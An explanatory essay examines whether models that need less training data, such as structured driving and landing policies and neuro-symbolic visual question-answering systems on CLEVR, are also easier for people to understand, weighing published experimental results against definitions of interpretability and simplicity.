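# Does needing less training data make a machine-learning model easier to understand?

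## The question and the terms it uses

Machine learning means fitting a computer program's behaviour to examples instead of writing it by hand. The result is a model, a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a speedometer reading, and returns an output, such as a label or a pressure on a pedal. The dominant kind of model is the neural network, in which layers of simple arithmetic units pass numbers to one another through adjustable weights. Neural networks are very capable, but they often need many examples, and people usually cannot follow how they get from input to output. Many researchers argue that building what people already know about the task into the model addresses both problems, because the model has less left to learn and what it does learn sits in parts that a person can recognise.

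A car that holds a steady speed shows the idea at its smallest. Zhu (2026), in *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans*, a robotics thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, draws the rule as a small graph built around one named variable, "desired speed". In the worked case the car is doing 40 and the desired speed is 60. The graph subtracts one from the other and holds the result, 20, as the speed gap. The gap goes to the accelerator, and the same gap with its sign reversed goes to the brake. On each route a gate turns negative numbers into zero, so the car never presses both pedals at once. What reaches the pedal is the gap times a constant, the gain:

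accelerator = gain × max(0, desired speed − actual speed)

brake = gain × max(0, actual speed − desired speed)

Zhu gives the output as 0.2 on the accelerator and 0 on the brake. The printed gain of 0.1 looks like a mistake, since 0.1 times 20 is 2, and an output of 0.2 needs a gain of 0.01.

Now suppose that the form of the rule is known but the desired speed and the gains are not, and that a driver who never makes mistakes gives a demonstration. At 40 the driver presses the accelerator to 0.2, and at 50 to 0.1. Those two readings fix a straight line, on which the pressure falls by 0.01 for each unit of speed and reaches zero at 60. A third reading, say 0.1 on the brake at 70, fixes the brake's gain, so three examples are enough to determine what the car should do at every speed.

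A general neural network has no such help. Even a small one, with the same single input, the same two outputs and two hidden layers of sixteen units, has 338 adjustable numbers. Countless settings of those numbers match the three examples exactly but give different outputs at 45 or at 90, so the network needs examples from across the whole range. No single weight in the trained network holds the desired speed, though an engineer could still find it by trying different inputs and watching for the point where the pedals change over.

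The comparison slightly favors the three-number rule, because somebody already knew the right form. If the driver also presses harder on hills, the rule's predictions on hills will be wrong no matter how many examples it receives.

### Structure, model class and sample complexity

*Task structure* means the facts about a task that people know before training starts: which variables matter, how they combine, and what form a good decision rule takes. For the car, these include the facts that speed matters, that paint colour does not, and that the pedals should respond to a difference. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer, 2023), a survey of systems that learn by trial and reward, uses "structure" more narrowly, to mean side information about how a problem breaks down into parts. It lists four things that people use such information to improve: sample efficiency,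 generalization, interpretability and safety. The claim at issue here links sample efficiency and interpretability.

A *model class* is the set of functions that a learning method can choose from. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who wants to predict whether a mango is good from its colour and softness. Each is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, so every mango is a point in a square. One possible class contains every rule that divides the square with a straight line and classifies the mangoes on one side as good. Allowing quadratic curves gives a larger class, and allowing polynomial curves of any degree gives a still larger one. A neural network's class contains every function that some setting of its weights can produce.

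Building in task structure usually means choosing a smaller class, and the speed rule is an extreme case. A weaker way to build in knowledge is to keep a large class but prefer some of its members over others.

*Sample complexity* is the number of training examples that a method needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. The definition used in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) depends on a tolerance for error and an acceptable chance of failure. If the tolerance is five percentage points and the acceptable chance of failure is one in a hundred, the sample complexity is a number of examples large enough that, whatever process generates the data, the method has a 99% probability of returning a model whose error is within five percentage points of that of the best model in the class.

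That definition compares a model with the best one in its class, and the best model in a badly chosen class may be poor. Statisticians therefore split a model's total error in two. *Estimation error* comes from picking the wrong member of the class on limited data, and it shrinks with more examples. *Approximation error* is the error that remains even with the best member of the class, however many examples are available. The speed rule's trouble with hills is approximation error. A small class tends to lower estimation error but risks raising approximation error. The balance between them depends on how good the designer's knowledge of the task is, so it can't be determined from theory alone.

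Experimenters mostly use a looser notion of sample efficiency. Mohan and colleagues informally describe a method as more sample-efficient than a baseline if it earns a higher reward in the same number of time steps. Such a finding depends on the baseline, and a weak baseline can make almost any structure look efficient.

### What it takes to read a model

A *readable model* is one whose own computation a person can follow. "Follow" can mean different things, and the usual terms for them come from Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, first posted in 2016. Lipton complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent.

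*Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A person should be able to work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. The speed rule easily meets this standard because it requires only a subtraction and a multiplication. Lipton notes that this sense has two versions, because a decision tree (a branching list of yes-or-no questions) can be far too large to take in even when any one prediction follows a short path through it.

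*Decomposability* requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation, as "desired speed" does. Lipton warns against taking such explanations on trust. In a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative under the same label, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

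*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, it is possible to prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but no such proof covers modern deep learning. The term's meaning has since shifted. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) credits Lipton for the same three terms but applies "algorithmic transparency" to models whose mathematical path from input to output can be inspected.

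Even the small speed controller is interpretable in some of these senses but not all. Anyone can simulate it, and every node has a name. But if all eight weights in the graph can be adjusted, training has no unique solution, because doubling the weight just before the accelerator's gate and halving the one just after it leaves the car's behaviour unchanged. Zhu also reports that structured policies, the family that includes this controller, are more likely than ordinary networks to get stuck at a poor solution during training. Anyone who claims that built-in structure makes a model "interpretable" therefore needs to specify the sense, and usually one of the first two fits.

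Readability in any of these senses differs from a *post hoc* explanation, which a separate method supplies afterwards. Examples include a heat map of the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer, or a simple model that imitates a complicated one near a single input. The great advantage of these explanations is that the original model can stay as complicated and accurate as it is, but they may be plausible and wrong. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions and a second model puts the choices into words. The second model is trained to match explanations that human players gave, so its sentences may not describe what drove the first model's choice.

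Timing alone does not determine which side of this line a method falls on. Some researchers break a trained network into parts to recover the calculation it performs. The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), for instance, searches for short descriptions of the parameters that causally matter each time the network runs. If such a search succeeds, a person can follow the network's own computation, and it seems fair to count the network as readable even though the analysis came after training.

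A person can follow a formula without knowing why it holds. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use "interpretability" for a model's structure and "explainability" for its connection to knowledge of the subject. Their example is the set of formulas cosmologists use for the density of dark matter halos. The formulas are short and everyone knows how each parameter changes the curve, but nobody can explain why the curve has that shape.

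### Four meanings of "simple"

The word "simple" can refer to at least four properties of a model, and the one that reduces the need for training data may not be the one that makes a model easier to understand. This matters because the claim that models needing less data are easier to understand gets much of its appeal from the idea that simple models are both.

The easiest thing to count is a model's parameters. Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2025) start there in *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge*, arguing that a meaningful structure has fewer parameters to tune and so inherently requires fewer samples. The speed controller has eight weights, five of which are plus or minus one. But the number of parameters can be a very poor guide to how much data a model needs. For example, the rule that labels a number x by whether sin(αx) is positive or negative has a single parameter,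 α. Yet for any number of points, there is a set of that many points on which the rule can reproduce every possible pattern of labels, given a suitable α for each. Because the rule could have fitted any labels on those points, a method that uses it learns nothing from fitting the ones it saw.

A *small model class* is one with little flexibility, which learning theorists call capacity. On the mango square, straight lines can separate three mangoes into good and bad in every possible way, provided the three do not lie in a row, but they cannot do so for any set of four. The classical theorems tie the amount of data needed to capacity. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, capacity belongs to the class and not to the models inside it, so a small class can consist entirely of complicated models. For example, a class might contain just two neural networks, each with a billion fixed weights.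 A modest number of examples would be enough to tell which is clearly better, even though nobody can understand either network.

A model has a *short description* if it can be written down in few bits. At most 2^k functions can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, so few functions have short ones. Description length also explains why the other meanings are easy to confuse. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) shows how to convert both of the previous properties into it. Ten bits are enough to pick out one member of a class of 1,024, and if each parameter takes a fixed number of bits, description length grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

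The conversions hold only on those terms. Ten bits identify one of 1,024 models only for someone who already has the list, and the list itself may be enormous. A parameter may also need far more than a fixed number of bits. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) fits any dataset with one parameter, but that parameter may run to tens of thousands of digits. Conversely, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) recommends combining a very flexible class of functions with a bias towards those that compress well, so a model may have a vast number of parameters and still have a fairly short description. The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in, so changing the encoding can reverse which of two models has the shorter description.

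*Ease for a human reader.* Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. That is a sensible working standard, but ease also depends on more than size. A card full of unfamiliar symbols is still hard to understand, and *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) argues that shorter rules are not necessarily more interpretable. The type of model doesn't determine ease either. Lipton observes that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. According to Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, cognitive simplicity matters for users rather than computational simplicity.

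The speed controller happens to be simple in all four ways at once, which makes it a good illustration and a poor test.

### The positions in dispute

The argument for built-in structure is that designing a model around known facts about its task leaves a smaller set of possible models to search, so training needs less data, and also gives the model parts a person can recognise, so its decisions are easy to follow.

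Other researchers, most prominently Rudin, hold that most problems with noisy outcomes have many accurate models, that at least one of these is readable, and that the main task is finding it.

Sceptics of the link reply that a method can come to need less data without producing more readable models, and the reverse. They argue that the amount of data needed depends on the class of models the method searches and how it searches that class, while readability depends on the individual model and its reader.

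Some researchers prefer to train large models on as much data as they can get. They aim to make the models' computation understandable, either by separating a trained network into parts they can study or by training it so that those parts are easy to separate.

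## The case for built-in task structure: driving and landing policies

Before Zhu's experiments with structured policies, researchers already hoped that one design choice could both save data and make a model readable. Le (2020), in *New Frameworks for Structured Policy Learning*, listed data efficiency and interpretability among the practical requirements that black-box learning often fails to meet, and proposed building in domain knowledge as the remedy. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, discussed reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward. They wrote that one may expect interpretable systems to be easier to train, "more data efficient" and easier to transfer to new domains, because of the same built-in assumptions that make them interpretable. They listed this among the reasons for wanting such systems, without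 giving a measurement. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reported that no general method was then known for making deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, both interpretable and good at its task.

Structured policies come closer to a test, because Zhu relies on the same graph for both benefits.

### A graph of named variables

A policy is a rule that turns what a system observes into what it does next. Zhu writes a structured policy as ⟨V, P, E, Θ⟩:

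- V is the set of variables, each with a name. Some are observations, such as "current speed", and some are actions, such as "brake". The rest are latent, which means that the policy computes them on the way, as it does "target speed".
- P is the set of operations, such as adding, taking a minimum or clipping a number to a range.
- E is the set of arrows. Each runs from a variable to an operation or from an operation to a variable, and no path leads back to its start.
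- Θ gives every arrow a weight.

A computer or a person can run the policy, starting from the observations. Each arrow multiplies the value at its tail by its weight. Each operation combines the values that arrive along its incoming arrows, and every variable that is not an observation takes its value from exactly one arrow. The calculation ends when all the actions have values. The controller that holds a car at its desired speed is a structured policy with eight arrows.

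These graphs are usually sparse. The number of arrows grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables, whereas an ordinary network connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. Sparsity leaves fewer weights to fit, and Zhu thinks it should also reduce what roboticists call causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that merely accompanies the right action. For example, a driving policy might learn to brake whenever the dashboard brake light is already on. It can't learn this if its graph has no arrow from that light to the brake.

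### From a description to a working policy

Zhu trains these policies by behaviour cloning. An expert performs the task while a computer records each situation and the expert's response. Training then adjusts the policy's weights until its actions resemble the expert's. Unusually, the expert also explains the strategy in words. Zhu and colleagues introduced the resulting policies in 2025 as Knowledge Informed Models.

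The explanation goes to a large language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments), a neural network that is trained on text and can also write computer code. The prompt contains the expert's description and a list of the available inputs and outputs, but no worked example. The language model first extracts the variables. It then orders them as the policy must compute them and lists what each one depends on and whether each dependence is positive or negative. Zhu and colleagues found that without this planning step, the model sometimes left out connections. Finally, it writes the graph as a program in PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks.

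The expert's description contains hardly any numbers, so the language model fills in rough starting weights, such as 0.1 for a positive relationship and −0.1 for a negative one. Gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error, then fits most of the weights to the demonstrations. It can't fit a few parameters, such as the limits of a clipping operation, so Zhu tries a grid of values for those and keeps the best.

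Part of the program that GPT-4o wrote for landing a spacecraft shows what the demonstrations have to add. With its starting weights, it computes

target heading = 0.1 × horizontal position + 0.1 × horizontal speed, clipped to between −0.5 and 0.5

heading adjustment = 0.1 × target heading − 0.1 × angle − 0.1 × rate of turn

While the craft is in the air, the heading adjustment is the score for firing the left engine, and its negative is the score for firing the right one. Suppose the craft is upright and not turning, at horizontal position 0.5 with a horizontal speed of 0.2. The target heading is then 0.07 and the adjustment 0.007. Doing nothing has a starting score of 0.1, so the scores for these actions differ very little before training. The policy starts with reactions of the correct sign, but it still has to learn the size of each one from the demonstrations.

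### Landing and racing from a few demonstrations

Lunar Lander and Car Racing are simulated tasks from Gymnasium, a public collection of test environments. In Lunar Lander, the policy receives eight numbers (position, speed, angle, rate of turn, and whether each leg touches the ground) and at each time step either fires one of three engines or does nothing. A successful landing takes about 200 time steps. Each step is a training example, so five demonstrations provide about a thousand examples, most of them very similar to their neighbours.

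The structured policy for this task has 15 parameters. Given the same demonstrations, it had a landing success rate more than 20 percentage points higher than an ordinary network with a similar number of parameters, and more than 7 points higher than a network 25 times larger. Zhu repeated the comparison with 20 different sets of demonstrations, testing on 100 random starts each time, and all but one of the differences were statistically significant.

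The 7-point lead is the more informative of the two. Even with a single hidden unit, a fully connected network with eight inputs and four outputs has 17 parameters. A network as small as the structured policy therefore has to reduce all eight readings to one or two numbers before choosing an engine, which is unlikely to work well.

The set-up also favoured the structured policy because its graph and its training data came from the same program. The "expert" in Lunar Lander was a short program that comes with Gymnasium. Zhu and colleagues described its strategy in words, gave the description to GPT-4o, and used the program's successful landings as demonstrations. The graph therefore had nearly the same form as the rule that produced the data, which left almost no approximation error. With ten demonstrations, the structured policy succeeded 89.1% of the time, against 89.0% for the program itself.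 The experiment shows how little data is needed when the stated structure is right, but it doesn't test how often people state it correctly.

Car Racing is a harder test of that because the demonstrations came from a person, whose laps contain errors and vary between sessions. A researcher with long practice at the game drove 200 laps with a hand-held controller and also wrote the description of the strategy. The reward is 1,000 times the fraction of the track covered, minus 0.1 points per time step, so fast, complete laps score highest.

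The structured policy drove well and consistently after training on as few as two demonstrations, and with more demonstrations it continued to outperform an ordinary network with 200 times as many parameters. Trained on ten, it averaged a reward of 921.6, slightly more than the researcher's 913.5. If both completed the track, the policy took about 80 fewer time steps per lap. Zhu attributes this to the graph filtering out some of the driver's mistakes, whereas an unstructured network imitates everything in the demonstrations equally.

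One line of the generated code helps to explain the difference. The researcher had written that steering should weaken as the car approaches top speed, since the car has rear-wheel drive and easily spins. The language model turned this into

steering = weight × (target heading − current heading) × (1 − current speed)

where speed runs from 0 to 1. The same error in heading produces eight times as much steering at a speed of 0.2 as at 0.9. The ordinary network had to infer this caution from examples, and two laps by a driver who never lost control contain little sign of it. In one run that Zhu shows, the network over-steers and leaves the track, while the structured policy holds the road from the same start.

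Zhu also tested policies trained on ten clean demonstrations by adding random noise to their actions as they drove. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, on controls that run from −1 to 1, the structured policy kept about 65% of its reward, while the network's reward fell much more steeply. The structured policy had more room for error because it followed its instructions to stay near the centre line, whereas the network tended to cut corners tightly.

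Further runs with ten demonstrations separate the effect of the graph from that of its starting weights. The ± figures show the spread across ten separately trained policies in Lunar Lander, but the spread of a single policy across 100 tracks in Car Racing.

| Policy | Lunar Lander success rate | Car Racing reward |
|---|---|---|
| Graph written by the language model | 0.891 (± 0.184) | 921.6 (± 10.3) |
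| Graph written by a researcher | 0.880 (± 0.086) | 922.0 (± 7.9) |
| Same method, random starting weights | 0.702 (± 0.390) | 824.4 (± 79.9) |
| Expert who gave the demonstrations | 0.890 | 913.5 (± 10.9) |

It made little difference whether the language model or a person wrote the graph. The starting weights mattered much more. With random starting weights, the lander's success rate fell from 0.891 to 0.702, and the spread of 0.390 means that some of the ten policies landed reliably while others mostly failed. The hidden units of an ordinary network are interchangeable, so training can reach a good solution from almost any random start. In a structured policy, however, each variable has a specific role, and training may never correct a weight that starts with the wrong sign.

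This complicates the usual explanation that a small model class needs less data. The class is equally small in the first and third rows, but they differ in whether the language model has also supplied the direction of every relationship, and that information accounts for much of the benefit. The random-start version may well have no lead over the larger network, but Zhu does not compare the two directly.

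### When the teachers are not experts

Few people can write out a complete strategy for a task in one go, so *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) makes the method interactive for people without technical training. A user types an instruction, drives a demonstration with a game controller, watches the trained car, reads a short summary of its strategy, and then adds or removes whatever seems necessary. The language model, now GPT-5 mini, rewrites the graph after each new instruction, but a new demonstration only refits the weights.

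In the study, 17 people taught a racing car this way and another 17 taught an ordinary network by demonstration alone. Twenty-nine of the 34 reported little or no experience in developing AI. Everyone first practised driving, then taught for as long as they liked. Each person received $15, plus a bonus of up to $5 depending on how fast their finished car went.

On the track used for teaching, the two groups' cars performed about equally, with average speeds of 51.5 for the structured policies and 49.6 for the networks. The structured group had used less demonstration data, an average of 5,455 against 9,699. These figures are almost certainly time steps, although Zhu and colleagues label them as numbers of demonstrations. Training uses individual pairs of situation and action, and nobody could have driven thousands of laps in a session of about half an hour. In this simulator 1,000 steps last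 40 seconds, so the averages come to about 3.6 and 6.5 minutes of driving.

That 44% reduction is statistically significant (p = 0.020), but it measures how much data people chose to provide. Participants decided when to stop, and those teaching the network may have kept driving after it had stopped improving. The structured group could also change the car's behavior with instructions, which probably drew some of their effort away from driving. A firmer result would require training both kinds of policy on the same drives, using several amounts of data. The instructions may not have saved time either. Sessions averaged 36 minutes in the structured group and 28 in the other, although with so few people that difference could be due to chance.

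The results for unfamiliar conditions are stronger evidence, because every finished car faced the same tests. The structured policies had a higher average speed, by 8.1 on ten unseen tracks, by 8.5 from awkward starting positions on the familiar track, and by 11.0 with noise added to the controls. All three differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests, though the 95% confidence intervals are wide (1.8 to 14.4 for the unseen tracks). By chance, the four participants who played video games at least every other day were all in the network group. If anything, that should have given the networks better demonstrations, although these players might also have been happy to drive for longer.

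The networks matched their training data far more closely, with a typical error on the demonstrations of around 0.001, against 0.02 for the structured policies. A network with about 4,900 weights could reproduce nearly everything its teacher did, probably including the mistakes. The structured policies couldn't, but they drove better where the demonstrations gave no direct guidance. This is the pattern to expect if the smaller class of policies has lowered estimation error.

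Zhu and colleagues then tested which part of the method was responsible by retraining two alternatives on the data from the structured group. In one, the language model designed a graph without seeing any user's instructions. In the other, it used the instructions only to compute useful features, which it fed into an ordinary network. Both did significantly worse than the full method in every condition. The first result means that the graph has to fit what the particular teacher is doing, not just be sparse and use sensible named variables. The second suggests that the method's advantage is more than a good choice of inputs. However, the comparison is biased toward the structured policy, because users had chosen their demonstrations after watching that policy's mistakes.

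The users' instructions averaged 55 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about a tenth of what the earlier experts had written. A typical example is "Stay within the grey track". Most of the detail in these graphs therefore came from the language model, and the count of time steps leaves out the enormous amount of text used to train that model.

### Can people follow these policies?

In theory, the 15-parameter lander does well on Lipton's first two standards, as the speed controller did. There is much less evidence that people actually understand such policies.

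The best evidence comes from how some participants used the strategy summary. One summary described a desired speed of 25 near a sharp corner, marked as "border=1", and 85 elsewhere. The user then wrote an instruction to accelerate fully wherever the border value was below 0.4, and the language model put exactly that condition into the code. Zhu and colleagues see this as a common language between user and agent. The user had changed a particular condition inside the model by typing a sentence, which nobody could do with an ordinary network.

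Reusing a name is weaker evidence than it looks, though. In this policy's inputs, "border" is either 0 or 1 for each stretch of track, so any threshold between the two has the same effect. The user chose 0.4, which suggests they thought "border" measured sharpness on a scale, but the instruction still worked.

The variable names can mislead. One participant asked the car to move over when it was on the edge of the track, and the language model created a variable called "edge_proximity". It equals the car's distance from the centre line minus half the track's width, with negative results set to zero. Unless training changes the stored width, the variable stays at zero until the car has left the road.

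The language model also writes the summary before the weights are trained. The summary describes the planned graph and some constants, and it does not change if training later gives a weight an unexpected value. Zhu reports a pilot test in which this happened. The language model had included a weight linking the car's rate of turn to its steering, which should have been negative to damp the car's wobble. But in the demonstrations the car turned in the direction of steering whenever it went round a bend, so training made the weight positive and the wobble worse. The case also counts in favour of readability, because the fault lay in one weight with a known purpose and Zhu could say exactly what had gone wrong. However, finding the fault took someone who understood the controller, and Zhu advises that the human teacher must monitor training closely.

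The study included one indirect test of understanding, in which participants rated how well they expected their car to perform. For the track they had used, the average rating was 5.4 in the structured group and 4.3 in the network group. For unseen tracks the averages were 4.5 and 3.9, a difference that could easily be chance, even though the structured policies did perform better there. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the users could not identify the features that let their policies generalise. Someone who understood the policy might have noticed that it depended on the shape of the road ahead and not on anything specific to one track. The test gave no sign that reading the strategy helped people predict how the policy would do on a new track, though with 17 people in each group it could have missed a modest effect.

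No participant in the study had to predict what the car would do in a given situation, find a fault in its graph, or explain one of its decisions. Both groups found the system equally usable, so the instructions and summaries at least didn't make it harder to use. Zhu and colleagues call the feedback to users "still very primitive".

### What the method depends on

The most basic limit of structured policies is that somebody must be able to put the relevant knowledge into words. Zhu gives two examples of tasks where this is hard: social navigation, such as walking through a crowd, is too subtle, and in four-legged walking the machine's body differs too much from its teacher's. People know a lot about moving through a crowd, but they know very little of it as variables and dependencies. Someone who can state both the form of the rule and every number in it needs no demonstrations and can write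 the program directly, as was done for Gymnasium's lander. Structured policies are most useful between these extremes, where people can say that a car should slow down for a bend but not by how much.

The words also only help interpret the demonstrations and can't go beyond them. If a user says "go fast" and drives slowly, the policy learns that slow driving is fast. The policies have no memory, so they suit tasks where the right action depends only on the current situation. Zhu considers them unsuitable for anything that needs search or complex logic. The language model may also misinterpret the instructions and write a good program for a different goal. It designs the graph without access to the demonstrations, so it can't detect the mismatch.

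Perception is also missing. The original Car Racing task supplies images, which Zhu replaced with a list of positions and angles for the road ahead. A real car would need other models to extract those quantities from a camera, probably large networks that need a lot of training data. Glanois and colleagues had made the same complaint about earlier interpretable systems, which depended on hand-designed symbols and mostly solved toy problems. A language model now designs much of the graph, but a person still chose the inputs, and the two tasks are small.

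Zhu's results also don't directly confirm what Glanois and colleagues expected, because Glanois and colleagues studied learning from reward, which Zhu leaves for future work. In their survey, they describe finding a good policy and keeping it interpretable as goals that conflict more as problems grow. Many researchers have avoided the conflict by first training an opaque policy with whatever algorithm works best and then training a decision tree or a short program to imitate it. The result can be readable, but this method saves no data because the opaque policy still has to be trained.

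## The case for built-in task structure: answering questions about images

The driving policies received the road as a list of positions and angles. A camera supplies only pixels, and nobody can write down a formula that turns pixels into "red" or "cube". But once the objects in a picture have been identified, it is easy to write a program that counts the red ones. *Neuro-symbolic models* therefore use neural networks to recognise *concepts*, which are intermediate variables with human names such as "red", and explicit rules or programs to compute answers from them. As before, supporters expect that the networks will have less to learn and that people will be able to read the reasoning.

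Much of the evidence comes from CLEVR, a 2017 test of visual question answering. Its images are computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders that vary in colour, size and material. Its questions are also computer-generated, from 90 templates, and each is stored with the program that computes its answer. The training set has 70,000 images and about 700,000 questions.

### One question, step by step

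Suppose the question is "How many red objects are there?" and the picture shows four objects. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, built a system called NS-VQA that answers in three stages. In the first, neural networks outline each object and describe it, which turns the picture into a table (the real one also has positions):

| Object | Shape | Colour | Size | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
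| 1 | cube | red | large | metal |
| 2 | sphere | blue | small | rubber |
| 3 | cylinder | red | small | rubber |
| 4 | cube | green | large | rubber |

In the second stage, another network translates the question into a short program that takes the whole scene, keeps the red objects and counts them. In the third, ordinary Python code runs the program on the table, without using the image. The first step returns all four objects, the next keeps objects 1 and 3, and the last returns the count, 2. Harder questions use longer programs made of the same kind of steps. To find the colour of the cube to the right of the red object, the program keeps the red object, finds everything to its right, keeps the cube and looks up its colour.

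In *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019) kept the three stages but replaced the firm labels with probabilities. Their system, NS-CL, might give the four objects a 0.97, 0.02, 0.95 and 0.01 probability of being red. The counting step adds these to get 1.95, which rounds to 2. Using probabilities lets the system learn perception from answers alone. If the correct answer were 3, gradient descent would raise the probabilities slightly. Over many thousands of questions, the network learns a meaning of "red" that fits the answers, without anyone labelling objects as red.

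### Near-perfect scores in 2018 and 2019

Yi and colleagues claimed that NS-VQA copes with long chains of reasoning, needs less data and memory, and is fully transparent. It answered 99.8% of CLEVR's questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people.

Whether the system needs less data depends on what one counts. Yi and colleagues started training the question-reading network with only 270 example programs, three per template, whereas several rival systems used all 700,000. The network then practised on all the question-answer pairs, with a reward whenever its program produced the right answer. Training the perception component took another 4,000 images, each with an outline and full description of every object. When every question came with a program, the system also reached 99.8% accuracy with only 9,000 questions.

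NS-CL needed no example programs or object descriptions. Mao and colleagues compared it with two strong neural networks, TbD and MAC. TbD combines small trained modules to match each question's program, and MAC answers by shifting its attention over the image several times. The "Object" versions in the table receive features of separate objects instead of the whole image, and the "Mask" versions attend only to pixels that belong to objects.

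| Model | Accuracy with 10% of the images | Accuracy with 100% |
|---|---|---|
| TbD | 54.2% | 99.1% |
| TbD-Object | 52.6% | 84.1% |
| TbD-Mask | 55.0% | 99.0% |
| MAC | 67.3% | 98.9% |
| MAC-Object | 51.2% | 79.5% |
| MAC-Mask | 68.4% | 98.7% |
| NS-CL | 98.9% | 99.2% |

The best models are nearly tied when trained on all the images, but NS-CL leads its closest rival by 30.5 percentage points when both are trained on a tenth of them. NS-CL's own accuracy drops by 0.3 points with the smaller training set.

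The 10% figure makes NS-CL look somewhat more data-efficient than it is. Its object detector had already learned from 4,000 other CLEVR images with a box around each object. Mao and colleagues also generated 20 questions for each training image, about twice as many as CLEVR supplies, and sorted them from easy to hard by the depth of their programs. Without that ordering, training did not converge. The detector probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because the "Object" networks received the same kind of object features and did worse than the original versions. But Mao and colleagues attribute the worse results to the design of those networks, so the comparison does not isolate the detector's effect.

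### Why the reasoning needs no data

Mao and colleagues attribute the saving to NS-CL having less to learn. NS-CL has to learn what "red" and "left" look like and how to translate questions into programs, while TbD and MAC also have to learn how to carry out steps such as counting. NS-CL's counting step is fixed code, so no quirk of the training data can make it count wrongly. The code excludes from the model class every function that recognises the objects correctly but then miscounts or miscompares them, and the smaller class has a lower estimation error.

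On CLEVR this adds almost no approximation error, because the questions were generated from programs in nearly the same language. The lunar lander example had a similar advantage, since its graph and its demonstrations came from the same source. *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2025), a survey, treats the 99.8% result as evidence that explicit structure helps when the images are clean and the set of possible programs is well defined.

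If this explanation is right, most of the remaining need for data should lie in perception. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe, 2026) reports results on CLEVR that fit this prediction. Tiwari and colleagues trained a perception network on 70,000 images and varied how many of them had labels. With labels on 700 images, the network got 88% of sizes right but only 22% of colours. With labels on every image, it got 91% of colours right. They then passed the network's output to a program that searches for logical rules. The program found the rule "contains a yellow sphere" even at the lowest level of labelling. It failed to find "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube" with labels on a quarter of the images but succeeded with labels on three quarters. The system therefore still needed perceptual data despite its explicit reasoning,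 and it needed more labels for rules that combined more concepts.

### What a person can see in the program

Both systems leave a trace that lists each step of the program and its result. Mao and colleagues show how the trace helps diagnose errors. When NS-CL was asked for the colour of the big box to the left of the blue metal cylinder, it stopped at the first step because it found no such cylinder. Its description of the object showed that it had classified the cylinder as rubber. In another case, on a photograph, NS-CL gave the right answer, which accuracy figures would count as a success, but the trace showed that it had picked out a dish instead of the cake.

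The rival networks don't produce descriptions of individual objects that can be inspected, so Mao and colleagues tested them with simple questions of the form "How many red objects are there?" IEP scored 96.9% on CLEVR as a whole but answered 91.0% of the colour questions correctly, against 99.0% for NS-CL, so its high score on complicated questions had hidden that it was less accurate on colour.

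The trace goes back only as far as the table, though. Yi and colleagues trained NS-VQA on a version of CLEVR in which cubes were always grey, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders were always red, green, purple or cyan. It scored 99.8% on new images of that kind, but when the colours were swapped it scored 63.9%, below all four neural networks in the comparison. The perception network had learned to use colour to identify shape, so a red cube could enter the table as a cylinder. Every later step would then be correct and readable, but the trace wouldn't show why the network had labelled the cube a cylinder.

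Yi and colleagues repaired the fault by giving the shape recogniser grey-scale images, which raised the score on swapped colours to 98.4% without any new examples of them. The repair was easy because the system was divided into separate parts. It also built task structure into perception, because it used the designers' knowledge that colour has no bearing on shape.

Marra, Genevès and colleagues state this limit in general terms in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, a paper from an October 2026 workshop. An explanation drawn from the program is faithful to the program's computation but does not explain how the neural network produced its symbols. The researchers suggest studying the network separately, for example by looking for circuits, the small parts that produce one behaviour. They also warn of reasoning shortcuts, where a model answers correctly although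 its concepts have the wrong meanings.

### Furniture instead of blocks

CLEVR's shapes are so plain that perception can be almost perfect. *PTR* (Hong, Yi and colleagues, 2021) introduced a harder test, with about 70,000 synthetic images of furniture and questions about the parts, such as how many legs a table has, whether a door is perpendicular to a leg bar, or whether a tilted chair is stable. People answered 84.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 62.1% for NS-VQA and 59.8% for the best neural network. Hong and colleagues credit NS-VQA's lead to its extra training information, including outlines of the parts, their attributes and example programs.

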